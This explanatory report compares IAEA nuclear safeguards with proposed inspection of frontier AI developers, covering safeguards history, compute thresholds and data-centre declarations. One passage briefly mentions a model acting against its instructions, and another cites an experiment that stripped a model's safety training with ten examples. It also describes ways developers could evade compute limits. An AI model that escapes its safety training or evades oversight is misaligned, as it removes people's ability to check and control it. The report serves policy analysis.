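# Nuclear safeguards as a model for inspecting licensed AI developers

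## What nuclear safeguards are and why they are proposed for AI

Nuclear safeguards are technical measures that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, uses to verify that states with civilian nuclear programmes do not divert nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons (Madden 2026, *Viewpoint*). Inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, compare the results with the operator's records, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. Safeguards are separate from nuclear safety, which deals with accidents, and nuclear security, which deals with theft and sabotage. The owner of a safe, well-guarded reactor could still remove plutonium from it for a bomb.

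Since 2023, some AI executives, officials and researchers have suggested a similar inspectorate for the companies and state bodies that build the most capable AI systems.

### How the same plants serve reactors and weapons

Reactors and fission bombs both use fissile material, whose nuclei split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, which split other nuclei. The isotopes (variants of an element that differ in nuclear mass) most often used are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. According to the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, nearly all the rest is uranium-238, and plutonium has to be made in a reactor. A state that wants a bomb therefore needs industrial plants to obtain either material, and it might also want most of these plants for electricity.

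Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. The most common type of power reactor, the light-water reactor, uses uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. A practical weapon needs at least about 50 per cent, and analysts assume that the nuclear powers use 10 to 25 kg of uranium enriched to over 90 per cent in each weapon. Most of the work of reaching 90 per cent is done at much lower levels of enrichment. Engineers measure this work in separative work units. Making a kilogram of 13.5 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about as many units as making a kilogram at 90 per cent from 13.5 per cent uranium. But each kilogram at 90 per cent requires about seven kilograms at 13.5 per cent, so about 85 per cent of the total work is done by the time the uranium reaches 13.5 per cent. By the same measure, assuming waste with 0.3 per cent uranium-235, a plant that has made 4 per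 cent reactor fuel has already done about two-thirds of the work towards weapons material, and nothing physical stops its operator from feeding that fuel back in to enrich it further.

Plutonium is instead made in reactors, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. A chemical process called reprocessing can then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. About 5 to 8 kg is enough for a simple device. Weapon designers prefer plutonium that is at least 93 per cent plutonium-239, and purity falls the longer the fuel stays in the core, because heavier isotopes build up. An operator who wants weapons-grade plutonium therefore removes the fuel after two to six months, while one who wants cheap electricity leaves it in longer. The plutonium in spent fuel from light-water reactors is typically less than 80 per cent plutonium-239. Less pure plutonium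 gives uncertain yields and dangerous radiation, though the NPT Briefing Book mentions claims that devices have exploded with it. For some reactors, then, the refuelling schedule is what distinguishes civil from military use, and an inspector can learn it only by watching the plant over time.

### From the Statute of 1957 to the Additional Protocol

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953. Its Statute, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), came into force on 29 July 1957. Article II requires the Agency to promote atomic energy throughout the world and to ensure, so far as it is able, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. The drafters envisioned something like a fuel bank, in which members could hand over fissionable material for the Agency to pass on to other members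 for peaceful projects. The Agency would store the material in its own depots, spread out so that no country or region held too much, and would inspect the projects it assisted. In practice, supplier states mostly dealt directly with their customers, and the Agency's banking role stayed small.

Neither the Statute nor the inspection rules that the Agency adopted in 1965 and extended in 1966 and 1968 obliged a state to open a plant it had built for itself. Under these rules, known as INFCIRC/66 and reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a plant or a batch of material comes under safeguards if it arrives through an Agency project, if the parties to a supply deal ask for inspection, or if the state volunteers it. Material produced in a safeguarded plant, or with safeguarded material, also comes under inspection. A state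 could still keep one reactor under inspection and run a home-built one that inspectors could not enter.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. All other parties renounce nuclear weapons and, under Article III, accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In exchange, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, an executive body of member states, approved a model text for these safeguards agreements, INFCIRC/153, in 1971. An agreement based on it is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA).

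For two decades, inspectors under these agreements mostly checked what states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they uncovered a hidden weapons programme in Iraq, which had a CSA, and in 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol (AP), INFCIRC/540. A state that brings an AP into force gives the Agency more information and access to more places, so that inspectors can look for activities the state has not declared. No state has to accept one. The European Union regards the CSA and the AP together as the current standard of verification under the NPT, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. However, the Union can only urge the remaining states to join.

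### Kinds of agreement and what inspectors conclude

Most states under safeguards have a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have voluntary offer agreements instead. Under these, the state lists civilian facilities, the IAEA chooses some of them to inspect, and the state may withdraw material from safeguards under the agreement's terms. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, have item-specific agreements on the INFCIRC/66 model, which cover only particular plants and materials.

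The IAEA publishes its findings each year in a Safeguards Statement. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 182 had CSAs, and 137 of those also had APs. The Statement for 2025 again lists 190 states, 138 of them with both a CSA and an AP, according to *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026), a Japanese-language notice from Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority.

| Agreement | What the Agency concluded | States in 2024, from the IAEA | States in 2025, from the Nuclear Regulation Authority |
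|---|---|---|---|
| CSA and AP | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 | 75 |
| CSA and AP | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 61 | 63 |
| CSA without AP | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 31 | 32 |
| CSA without AP | As above for some facilities, no conclusion for others | 0 | 1 |
| CSA with an old small quantities protocol | None | 15 | 11 |
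| Voluntary offer | Material under safeguards at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows | 5 | 5 |
| Item-specific | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 | 3 |

The finding in the top row, called the broader conclusion, rests on two negative results: inspectors saw no sign that the state had diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities. More than a quarter of a century after the AP appeared, only about two states in five have it. The 63 states in the second row are not being accused of anything, because the Agency has not finished evaluating whether undeclared material or activities exist there. According to the EEAS, Ukraine missed the broader conclusion for 2025 because of conditions outside its control, and the Agency found no indication of a proliferation concern there.

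States for which the IAEA draws no conclusion generally have little or no nuclear material. They signed a simplified arrangement from 1974, called a small quantities protocol, and never updated it. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the original text suspends both the state's duty to give an initial report on its nuclear material and the Agency's right to verify anything in the country. The IAEA's Board called this a weakness in 2005 and approved a revised text. The Agency has since stopped drawing conclusions for states that keep the old one, which seems right, because it would have no inspections to base them on.

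Iran is the state for which the Agency drew a conclusion about some nuclear material but not all of it. Military attacks hit several Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and inspectors could not verify the material there afterwards, which included highly enriched uranium. The Agency drew no conclusion about that material and described the situation as a proliferation concern.

Published totals differ by one or two states. The IAEA counted 191 states with agreements in force on 30 June 2025. The Statement's total of 190 excludes North Korea, where the IAEA carried out no safeguards work, which probably explains the difference. In July 2026 Madden gave a total of 192, which matches the Statement's 190 plus Guinea and Somalia, whose agreements came into force that year.

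Safeguards combine a fairly small number of visits with a great deal of equipment and paperwork in between. Inspectors made nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states during 2025, according to figures shown at an Agency symposium and reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). They also collected nearly 1,000 samples and verified more than 24,000 seals. The Agency kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. In 2024, inspectors made slightly more visits, over 3,000, to more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

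### How developers make a frontier AI model

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time. The scarce resource needed to build one is computation, or compute, which comes from AI chips, processors designed to do very many simple arithmetic operations at once. A handful of firms design the best chips, and fewer can manufacture them. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the chips' finest features. Developers install tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in a data centre, a building or campus with a large power supply and cooling, and connect them with fast links so that they can work on one job.

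That job is the training run. A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that start out random. During training the chips take in text or other data in small pieces called tokens, compute the model's prediction of the next token, compare it with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. A common rule of thumb for the total compute is

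C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The six stands for roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four to work out the adjustment. A model with a trillion weights, all of them active on each of 17 trillion tokens, would take about 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can sustain something like 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so 25,000 of them would need about 116 days. Four times as many chips would need about a month, if the links between them kept up.

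Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding it for correct solutions to problems, and this stage has taken a growing share of compute. The result is a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file can run the model on far fewer chips than were needed to train it, and can adapt it at a small fraction of the original cost. A thief can copy the weights without removing the original, whereas a weapons programme has to produce each kilogram of plutonium, and a missing kilogram leaves a gap in the stock.

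### What licensing would mean, and who wants an "IAEA for AI"

Under a licensing scheme, a company or state body would need permission to develop models above some agreed level, and would keep it only while following rules that apply to all licensed developers. The rules might limit the size of training runs, require tests before release, or set a standard for protecting weights. An AI inspectorate would check compliance. The case for inspection resembles the one that led to the NPT. A party that cannot see what its rivals are doing has reason to fear that its own restraint will only put it behind. Licensing also resembles the nuclear bargain because it allows the activity to continue under conditions.

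National regulators, however, not the IAEA, license nuclear plants. The Agency makes its agreements with states and works through their safeguards authorities. Under INFCIRC/66, as reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, inspectors may not operate a facility or direct its staff, and the Agency may not ask a state to stop building or running a plant without an explicit decision of the Board. An international body that could grant and revoke licences would have powers the IAEA has never had. A scheme closer to the nuclear model would leave licensing to governments and have inspectors verify that governments were keeping their promises to one another. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" do not always say which they want.

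Calls for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) became common in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful AI projects would probably one day need something like the IAEA, with authority to inspect systems and require audits above a threshold of capability or compute. The next month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, and noted that only member states could create it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has since argued for an IAEA-like monitor alongside an international research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Researchers followed with detailed designs for such institutions.

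Others rejected the idea almost at once. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House in London argued in June 2023 that the nuclear governance model would not work for AI. Guterres's own advisory body on AI declined to recommend an agency in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), though it did not rule out an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, neither with any power to inspect. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Governments may change their minds, but a harder problem for anyone drafting the rules is that AI has no accepted line between civilian and military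 use like the one the NPT relies on.

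## Deciding who is bound and what is forbidden

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) binds states. A safeguards inspector may ask something of a power company only because the company's government has promised it. The people drafting an AI agreement would have to decide whether to copy that arrangement. They would also have to specify which act breaks the promise, which is harder.

### From the operator to the state to the IAEA

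A state that signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to impose the agreement's duties on its operators through its own law. The IAEA does not license anyone itself. Its *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) describes the steps. The government enacts laws on who may possess, use, import and export nuclear material, and gives an independent authority the power to enforce them. The operator of each plant appoints someone to run the accounts, measures the material, records every change and reports to the authority. The authority checks the reports for errors and omissions and sends them to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare them with the operator's records and with their own measurements.

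Under the guidance, states should "regulate and control" nuclear activities but may choose the legal form. Most use licences, which they need for nuclear safety anyway. An AI inspectorate could likewise work with a government that issues no licences, provided its law required developers to keep records, submit reports and admit inspectors.

The model text for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Under it the Agency verifies the findings of the state's own accounting system and avoids duplicating that system's work, though it must still take independent measurements. The state answers for its operators. If a company hides material, the government has failed to declare it, whether or not any official knew. (In the European Union, Euratom also has direct power over operators.)

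The IAEA's model text applies a state's duty to peaceful nuclear work on its territory, elsewhere under its jurisdiction, and anywhere else under its control. AI rules would need a scope at least as broad, because a data centre can stand in one country, belong to a company from a second and train a model for a developer in a third. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey that found 30 countries hosting public cloud facilities with the processors used for AI. A developer could avoid rules based only on territory by renting chips in a country outside the agreement, or rules based only on nationality by setting up a foreign subsidiary. Applying all three tests of territory, jurisdiction and control would make two or three governments responsible for the same training run, which seldom happens with reactors because they can't be rented over a network. Those governments would have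 to agree which of them reports the run.

Joining the NPT does not by itself bring inspectors in. In June 2025, 55 years after the treaty came into force, three parties still had no comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA), according to the IAEA. These delays did little harm, because the countries concerned had almost no nuclear material. A country with no large data centre today might have one in two or three years, so an AI treaty would need a deadline, with a penalty for missing it.

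### What safeguards are meant to detect

Under paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153, the objective of safeguards is to detect in good time if a state diverts significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful activities to nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". The prospect of getting caught early should also discourage states from trying. The agreement's "exclusive purpose" is to verify that nobody has diverted material. It gives an inspector who notices a cracked pipe no power to order a repair. The Agency also publishes safety standards and sends review teams at governments' invitation, but that work is separate from safeguards.

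Proposals for AI tend to blur the distinction between checking for diversion and ensuring safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) offers one of the fuller designs for an AI agency, but describes the IAEA's monitoring as if it covered the safety and security of power plants. Much of what people fear from frontier AI looks more like an accident than a diversion. A licensed developer might follow every rule and still train a model that acts against its instructions. Inspectors following the safeguards model could confirm that the developer had trained only what it had permission to train, but not whether the regulator should have given that permission.

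The words "purposes unknown" mean the Agency does not have to prove that missing plutonium went into a bomb. Under paragraph 19, its Board of Governors can act once it finds that the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", after giving the state a reasonable chance to reassure it. The state therefore has to explain what happened to the material. An AI agreement would need the same rule for chip time that a developer cannot explain. Otherwise inspectors would have to reconstruct the forbidden run, perhaps after the developer had copied the weights elsewhere and wiped the machines.

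The ban on diversion also doesn't cover all military use. Paragraph 14 lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military purpose other than explosives, such as fuelling a submarine reactor. The state must tell the Agency, promise not to make weapons with the material, and report how much it holds outside safeguards. The Agency agrees to the timing and the reporting, but it doesn't approve the military activity or learn its secrets. Governments are unlikely to give up military AI, so an AI treaty would probably need a similar clause, which would leave a much wider gap. A submarine reactor takes a known quantity of uranium, which comes back under safeguards when it returns to peaceful use. But a government could train any model in a data centre it declared military, and inspectors would have no returned material to measure.

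### Why states accept inspection

Inspection was part of a bargain in which states received help with peaceful nuclear projects. The IAEA's Statute lists setting up safeguards among the agency's functions, alongside providing materials, equipment and facilities, exchanging information and training scientists. The NPT added a condition on trade: under Article III, no party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting states, made safeguards on all of the buyer's nuclear material the normal condition of supply. It exempted India in 2008. A state that refuses inspection can still build reactors, but it has far fewer suppliers to buy them from.

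In Belfield's proposal, AI chips take the place of reactors and fuel. Within a country, only developers that submit to oversight could accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. Between countries, the parties to Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant. There would be few suppliers, since the most important companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The suppliers would keep their leverage because chips go out of date within a few years, so a buyer could not rely on a stockpile for long. The rules would affect only a small share of chips, since Belfield and co-authors estimate that roughly one in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

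This would give a country like the United Arab Emirates a good reason to admit inspectors. It offers much less to the United States, which designs the leading chips and controls much of the trade in them. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely. The chips agreement would in principle give China a way to regain access, but China would have to accept inspection under rules drawn up by its rivals, and it has spent heavily on making its own chips instead. Neither country has a strong supply-side reason to join, but each might accept inspectors to learn what the other is doing, which is closer to the logic of arms control than to that of the NPT.

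### The nuclear-weapon states' exemption

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states admit inspectors only under their voluntary offers. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, counted ten facilities selected for inspection in the five states in 2024, out of at least 1,300 places that inspectors visited worldwide. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, also lists ten for 2022, with three each in France and the United Kingdom, two in China, and one each in Russia and the United States. The US facility was a storage site, as was the Russian one, although the United States runs more than 90 power reactors.

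These states also face a weaker test. They may withdraw material from safeguards, so the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) reports only that inspectors saw no sign of an "undeclared withdrawal".

Inspecting France to verify that it has no bomb would be pointless, since it already has one, and the treaty's drafters wanted to stop a sixth country from getting the bomb. The offers also served a commercial purpose. President Johnson made the American offer in December 1967 to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan, whose industries feared that inspection would put them at a disadvantage.

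The same exemption for AI would defeat most of the purpose of an inspectorate. Gomes reports figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in large clusters of AI chips and China has about 15 per cent. These figures are rough because they include only the clusters Epoch AI could identify. But an agency that inspected everyone except the two leaders would cover roughly a tenth of the capacity and almost none of the developers that other governments worry about. Voluntary offers could still be useful as a trial, letting inspectors learn the work at one or two data centres. They would do little to reassure a rival, because a government that chooses which sites to offer can leave out whatever it wants to hide.

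### Three candidates for the forbidden act

A nuclear inspector knows what the forbidden product is. For AI, proposals point to at least three different acts.

One act the rules could forbid is training a model above some amount of compute without permission. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compared recent proposals and found that their thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. National rules have mostly set higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties above 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports above 10²⁶. At the training speed given earlier for Nvidia's H100, a single chip would pass 10²¹ operations in about a month. Reaching 10²⁴ in a month would take around 1,000 chips, and reaching 10²⁶ around 100,000. The lowest threshold would therefore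 cover a university laboratory, while the highest would cover only a handful of companies. Any fixed threshold will also become outdated as methods improve.

Some proposals add an absolute ceiling. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that would reserve runs above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and ban anything above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors could verify a flat ban more easily than a permission, because they would need to know only the size of the run, not the terms a regulator had attached to it.

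Any rule based on training compute misses cheap changes made to a model afterwards. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2024), who undid a commercial model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A change that small uses too little compute to reach any plausible threshold.

A second candidate is using licensed chips for a run that nobody approved. This is the closest to diversion, because the inspectors know the chips are there and check whether the operator is using them as declared. IAEA guidance lists three objectives for every state with a CSA: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. An unapproved run in a registered data centre would correspond to undeclared production at a declared plant, and a run on hidden chips to undeclared activity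 elsewhere.

A limit on training compute is hard to enforce because chips have many legitimate uses. Developers can use the same machines to answer customers' requests in the morning and train a model at night, and they also run many small experiments. A developer could also split one large run into several that each stay under the limit, starting each from the weights that the last one produced. The rule would therefore have to count all the compute used to produce a set of weights, including that used to train any earlier model they came from.

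The third is deploying a model that no one has certified. Forbidding this is attractive because most harm to the public begins when people use a model, and a public release is easy to see. Belfield's proposal includes a version in which regulators could hold back a high-risk model until independent tests showed it to be acceptably safe. But the tests are not yet reliable enough for this. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot act as a certificate of safety. They also report an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model which fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A rule about release would also not cover a model that a company kept for its own use.

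An international inspectorate should probably build on the second candidate, in words close to paragraph 28. Diversion would mean using declared chips for a run above the threshold without the state's approval, or for purposes that the developer could not explain. A separate duty to declare all large clusters would make hiding one a breach in itself. Governments could leave the certification of models, which resembles licensing a reactor design, to their national regulators.

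### Is AI too general to inspect?

Some critics think no such definition could work. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, point out that a bomb requires special materials, which leave traces that inspectors can find even in tiny amounts. They argue that AI is mostly software with uses everywhere, and that the spread of open-source models makes it difficult or impossible to contain. They would rather copy the US Food and Drug Administration's staged approval of products.

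Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons for the objection. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Suppliers cannot deny others any input to AI the way they can deny them plutonium. And AI's strategic value grows gradually, whereas even one crude bomb changes a country's position. They accept that chips come closest to a controllable input, but they expect chip supply to become less concentrated and note that smugglers already move advanced Nvidia chips into China.

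Belfield answers the critics of 2023 by distinguishing the trained model from its training. Belfield concedes that the model is intangible, but training a frontier model takes huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten very large companies. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. If the trends of 2024 continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and about five gigawatts of power, which nobody could easily hide. Belfield says the argument would weaken if more compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers could spread a training run over many distant sites.

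That answer is good only for the largest runs. Gomes mentions a network that US prosecutors broke up in 2025 after it had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about two months, but a run of 10²⁶ would take them more than a year and a half. Smuggling on this scale would defeat a treaty with a low threshold but do much less damage to one with a high threshold. The generality of AI is not decisive either, because a rule about making the largest models need not cover every use of them. It does make inspection harder, since there are more trade secrets to protect and more innocent reasons to own chips.

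Belfield has no real reply to the point that AI capability is a matter of degree. Nuclear rules also draw lines across a continuous scale (uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent, by convention), but they guard against a weapon that either exists or does not. A developer that exceeded an AI threshold by a tenth would gain only a little, and other governments might not think it worth a crisis. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, if built, could create a jump comparable to acquiring a nuclear weapon.

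### Certifying jurisdictions instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), proposed an organisation that would certify jurisdictions and leave governments to regulate their own companies. It would check whether a state's rules for civilian AI, and its enforcement of them, met an international standard. Member states would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export chips to those jurisdictions.

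The scheme borrows from bodies that already judge governments in this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well a state oversees its airlines but does not license them. The Financial Action Task Force reviews countries' controls on money laundering and publishes lists of countries whose controls are weak. Banks then treat those countries with more caution.

Belfield contrasts this with the IAEA, which monitors particular plants, and adds that the two approaches lie on a spectrum. The IAEA does some of both. Its agreements bind the state, as certification would, and its inspectors then visit the plant to check whether the state's reports are true. Certification alone requires less of governments and protects companies' secrets better, so it might be easier to start with. But it depends on the state wanting its own rules to work. No government gains when its airliners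 crash, but one could gain a good deal if its leading AI developer quietly exceeded the limit, and an auditor who read only the regulations and the regulator's files might never find out.

### Laws that could play the state's part

In the United States, state laws come closest to supplying the national half of the chain. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the act will cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, require them to register and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, also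 effective at the start of 2027, goes furthest towards inspection. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

None of these laws requires a licence, so a developer that publishes its framework and files its reports may train whatever it likes. The laws do create some of what an inspectorate would need from a country, namely a list of the companies concerned, a duty to report and, in Illinois, an outside auditor with a right to inspect. But they deal mainly with safety, and an auditor checking a company against its own safety framework is not looking for an undeclared training run. A revenue test also leaves out government laboratories. Because the US Constitution bars individual states from making treaties, the federal government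 would have to sign any agreement and would probably need a federal law to carry it out.

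## Declaring facilities and their design

When a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) comes into force, the state has 60 days to describe its existing nuclear plants to the IAEA, according to the IAEA's guidance for states. Inspectors need this description, called design information, before they can plan any measurements, because it shows where nuclear material enters a plant, where it can leave and where it might collect on the way. An AI inspectorate would need similar information about data centres, which companies can build in months and refit even faster.

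### From the questionnaire to the site visit

The operator fills in a design information questionnaire, and the state's safeguards authority checks the answers and forwards them. The *Separate Storage Facilities Design Information Questionnaire* (2026) from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, begins with the site's name, address, owner, operator, purpose and status. The questions for an enrichment plant go much further. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) lists flow diagrams, design capacity, expected annual throughput, important equipment, waste systems, and a detailed account of how the operator measures uranium and how large the measurement errors are.

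IAEA staff then examine the answers and ask about anything missing or unclear. The IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* for enrichment plants also serves as their checklist. Under INFCIRC/153, they use the answers to decide where to measure material, when to schedule physical inventories, and where to put cameras and seals. These decisions go into the Subsidiary Arrangements, a detailed supplement that the state and the IAEA can change without amending the agreement.

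Inspectors then check that the builders are following the design. They may visit before anyone pours concrete, and they photograph the construction. Later they walk through the plant with the building plans and look for anything the plans leave out. At an enrichment plant, that means extra valves or pipes through which someone could feed in undeclared uranium or draw off the product. Inspectors also assess how much the equipment could process, since a plant with twice its declared capacity could process undeclared material as well. These visits continue for the life of the plant.

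Inspectors also draw up a list of essential equipment, without which the plant could not do its declared work. According to the IAEA guide, they treat the plant as capable of operating, even when it is shut down, from the day this equipment arrives until they have verified that the operator has removed or disabled it.

### When a state must declare a new plant

Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements sets the deadline for declaring new plants. The 1976 version normally required design information at least 180 days before a plant was due to receive nuclear material. Since the IAEA's Board of Governors changed the rule in 1992, a state must give notice as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first, and must send fuller information as the design develops. According to the US Department of Energy (2017), a detailed questionnaire is also due at least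 180 days before construction starts, and as-built designs are due at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives.

The Carnegie Endowment (2009) notes that the old rule did not give the IAEA enough time to prepare. Inspectors who arrive at a finished plant can't see inside the walls, and fitting a camera or a flow meter to working pipes is expensive. Madden recommends considering safeguards from the first designs, a voluntary practice known as safeguards by design. This often means putting power sockets, data cables and mounting brackets where inspectors will want them.

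The legal effect of the change matters more. Under the old code, a state that built an enrichment plant in secret broke no reporting rule until six months before the first uranium arrived. If a satellite photographed the site, the state could answer that its declaration was not yet due. Under the modified code, the undeclared building is itself a violation, and inspectors can establish it without finding any uranium.

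Iran has tested this distinction repeatedly. It accepted the modified code in February 2003, soon after the exposure of its centrifuge plant at Natanz. In 2007 it announced a return to the old version, and in 2009 it disclosed that it had been building another enrichment plant, near Qom. The IAEA held that a state cannot drop the code on its own, because INFCIRC/153 requires both parties to agree to any change in the Subsidiary Arrangements. Iran applied the code again under the nuclear deal of 2015 and stopped in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a CSA that does not apply the code. The IAEA has received no early design information for the reactors Iran has publicly said it will build, and it does not know the exact location of Iran's newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan.

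### Material balance areas and small holdings

Inspectors keep separate accounts for separate parts of a plant, called material balance areas. For each area, they must be able to determine how much nuclear material moves in or out in every transfer and, when necessary, how much is inside. The IAEA compares these accounts to bank accounts, with an opening balance, deposits, withdrawals and a closing balance. An enrichment plant might have one area for receiving and shipping cylinders, another for the centrifuge halls, a third for laboratories and weighing, and a fourth for waste. Within each area, inspectors choose key measurement points, such as the scales on which the operator weighs cylinders.

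Smaller material balance areas help inspectors locate a loss but require more measurements. INFCIRC/153 therefore ties the size of an area to how accurately inspectors can calculate its material balance. It also lets the IAEA combine areas, even at different sites, and lets a state ask for a special area around a commercially secret process, so that inspectors can account for what goes in and out.

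Some places use too little material to justify all this. The model agreement defines a facility partly by type, so that every reactor or enrichment plant counts, and partly by quantity: any other location counts if it customarily uses more than one effective kilogram. For plutonium, an effective kilogram is an ordinary kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more,

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × (enrichment)²

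so 25 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent makes one effective kilogram (25 × 0.2²), as does 625 kg of reactor fuel at 4 per cent. A hospital or university with less than this is a "location outside facilities". It reports its address, the use it makes of the material and its accounting procedures, but it does not have to supply a full plant design. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one location outside facilities.

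A state can also ask the IAEA to exempt small quantities altogether. The exempted plutonium and enriched uranium across the whole country may not exceed one kilogram in total (with low-enriched uranium counting for less than its weight), which is well short of the amount needed for a bomb. Without a national cap, a state could split a bomb's worth of material into many small exempt holdings.

### What a data-centre declaration would contain

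*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical check on the compute figures that developers report. A declaration of sites would let inspectors compare those figures with physical facilities. The questionnaire that nuclear safeguards use to collect design information would work fairly well for AI sites, except in dealing with tenants.

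| Item | What the operator would enter | Nearest nuclear entry | First due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and status | Address, buildings, stage of construction | The same | Decision to build |
| Owners and operator | Owner of the building, owner of the chips, company running them | Owner and operator | Decision to build |
| Power and cooling | Grid connection, generators on site, maximum load | Design capacity | Decision to build |
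| Planned expansion | Later halls, chip orders, options on more power | Planned modifications | Decision to build |
| Network layout | Groups of chips on one fast network, link speeds, links to other sites | Flow diagrams | Before chips arrive |
| Chips | Type, number, serial numbers, position in the building | Inventory of nuclear material | Delivery, then before first use |
| Tenants | Customers with large or long allocations, and their beneficial owners | None | Before first use |
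| Records | Job logs, bills and meter readings available to inspectors | Accounting procedures | Before first use |

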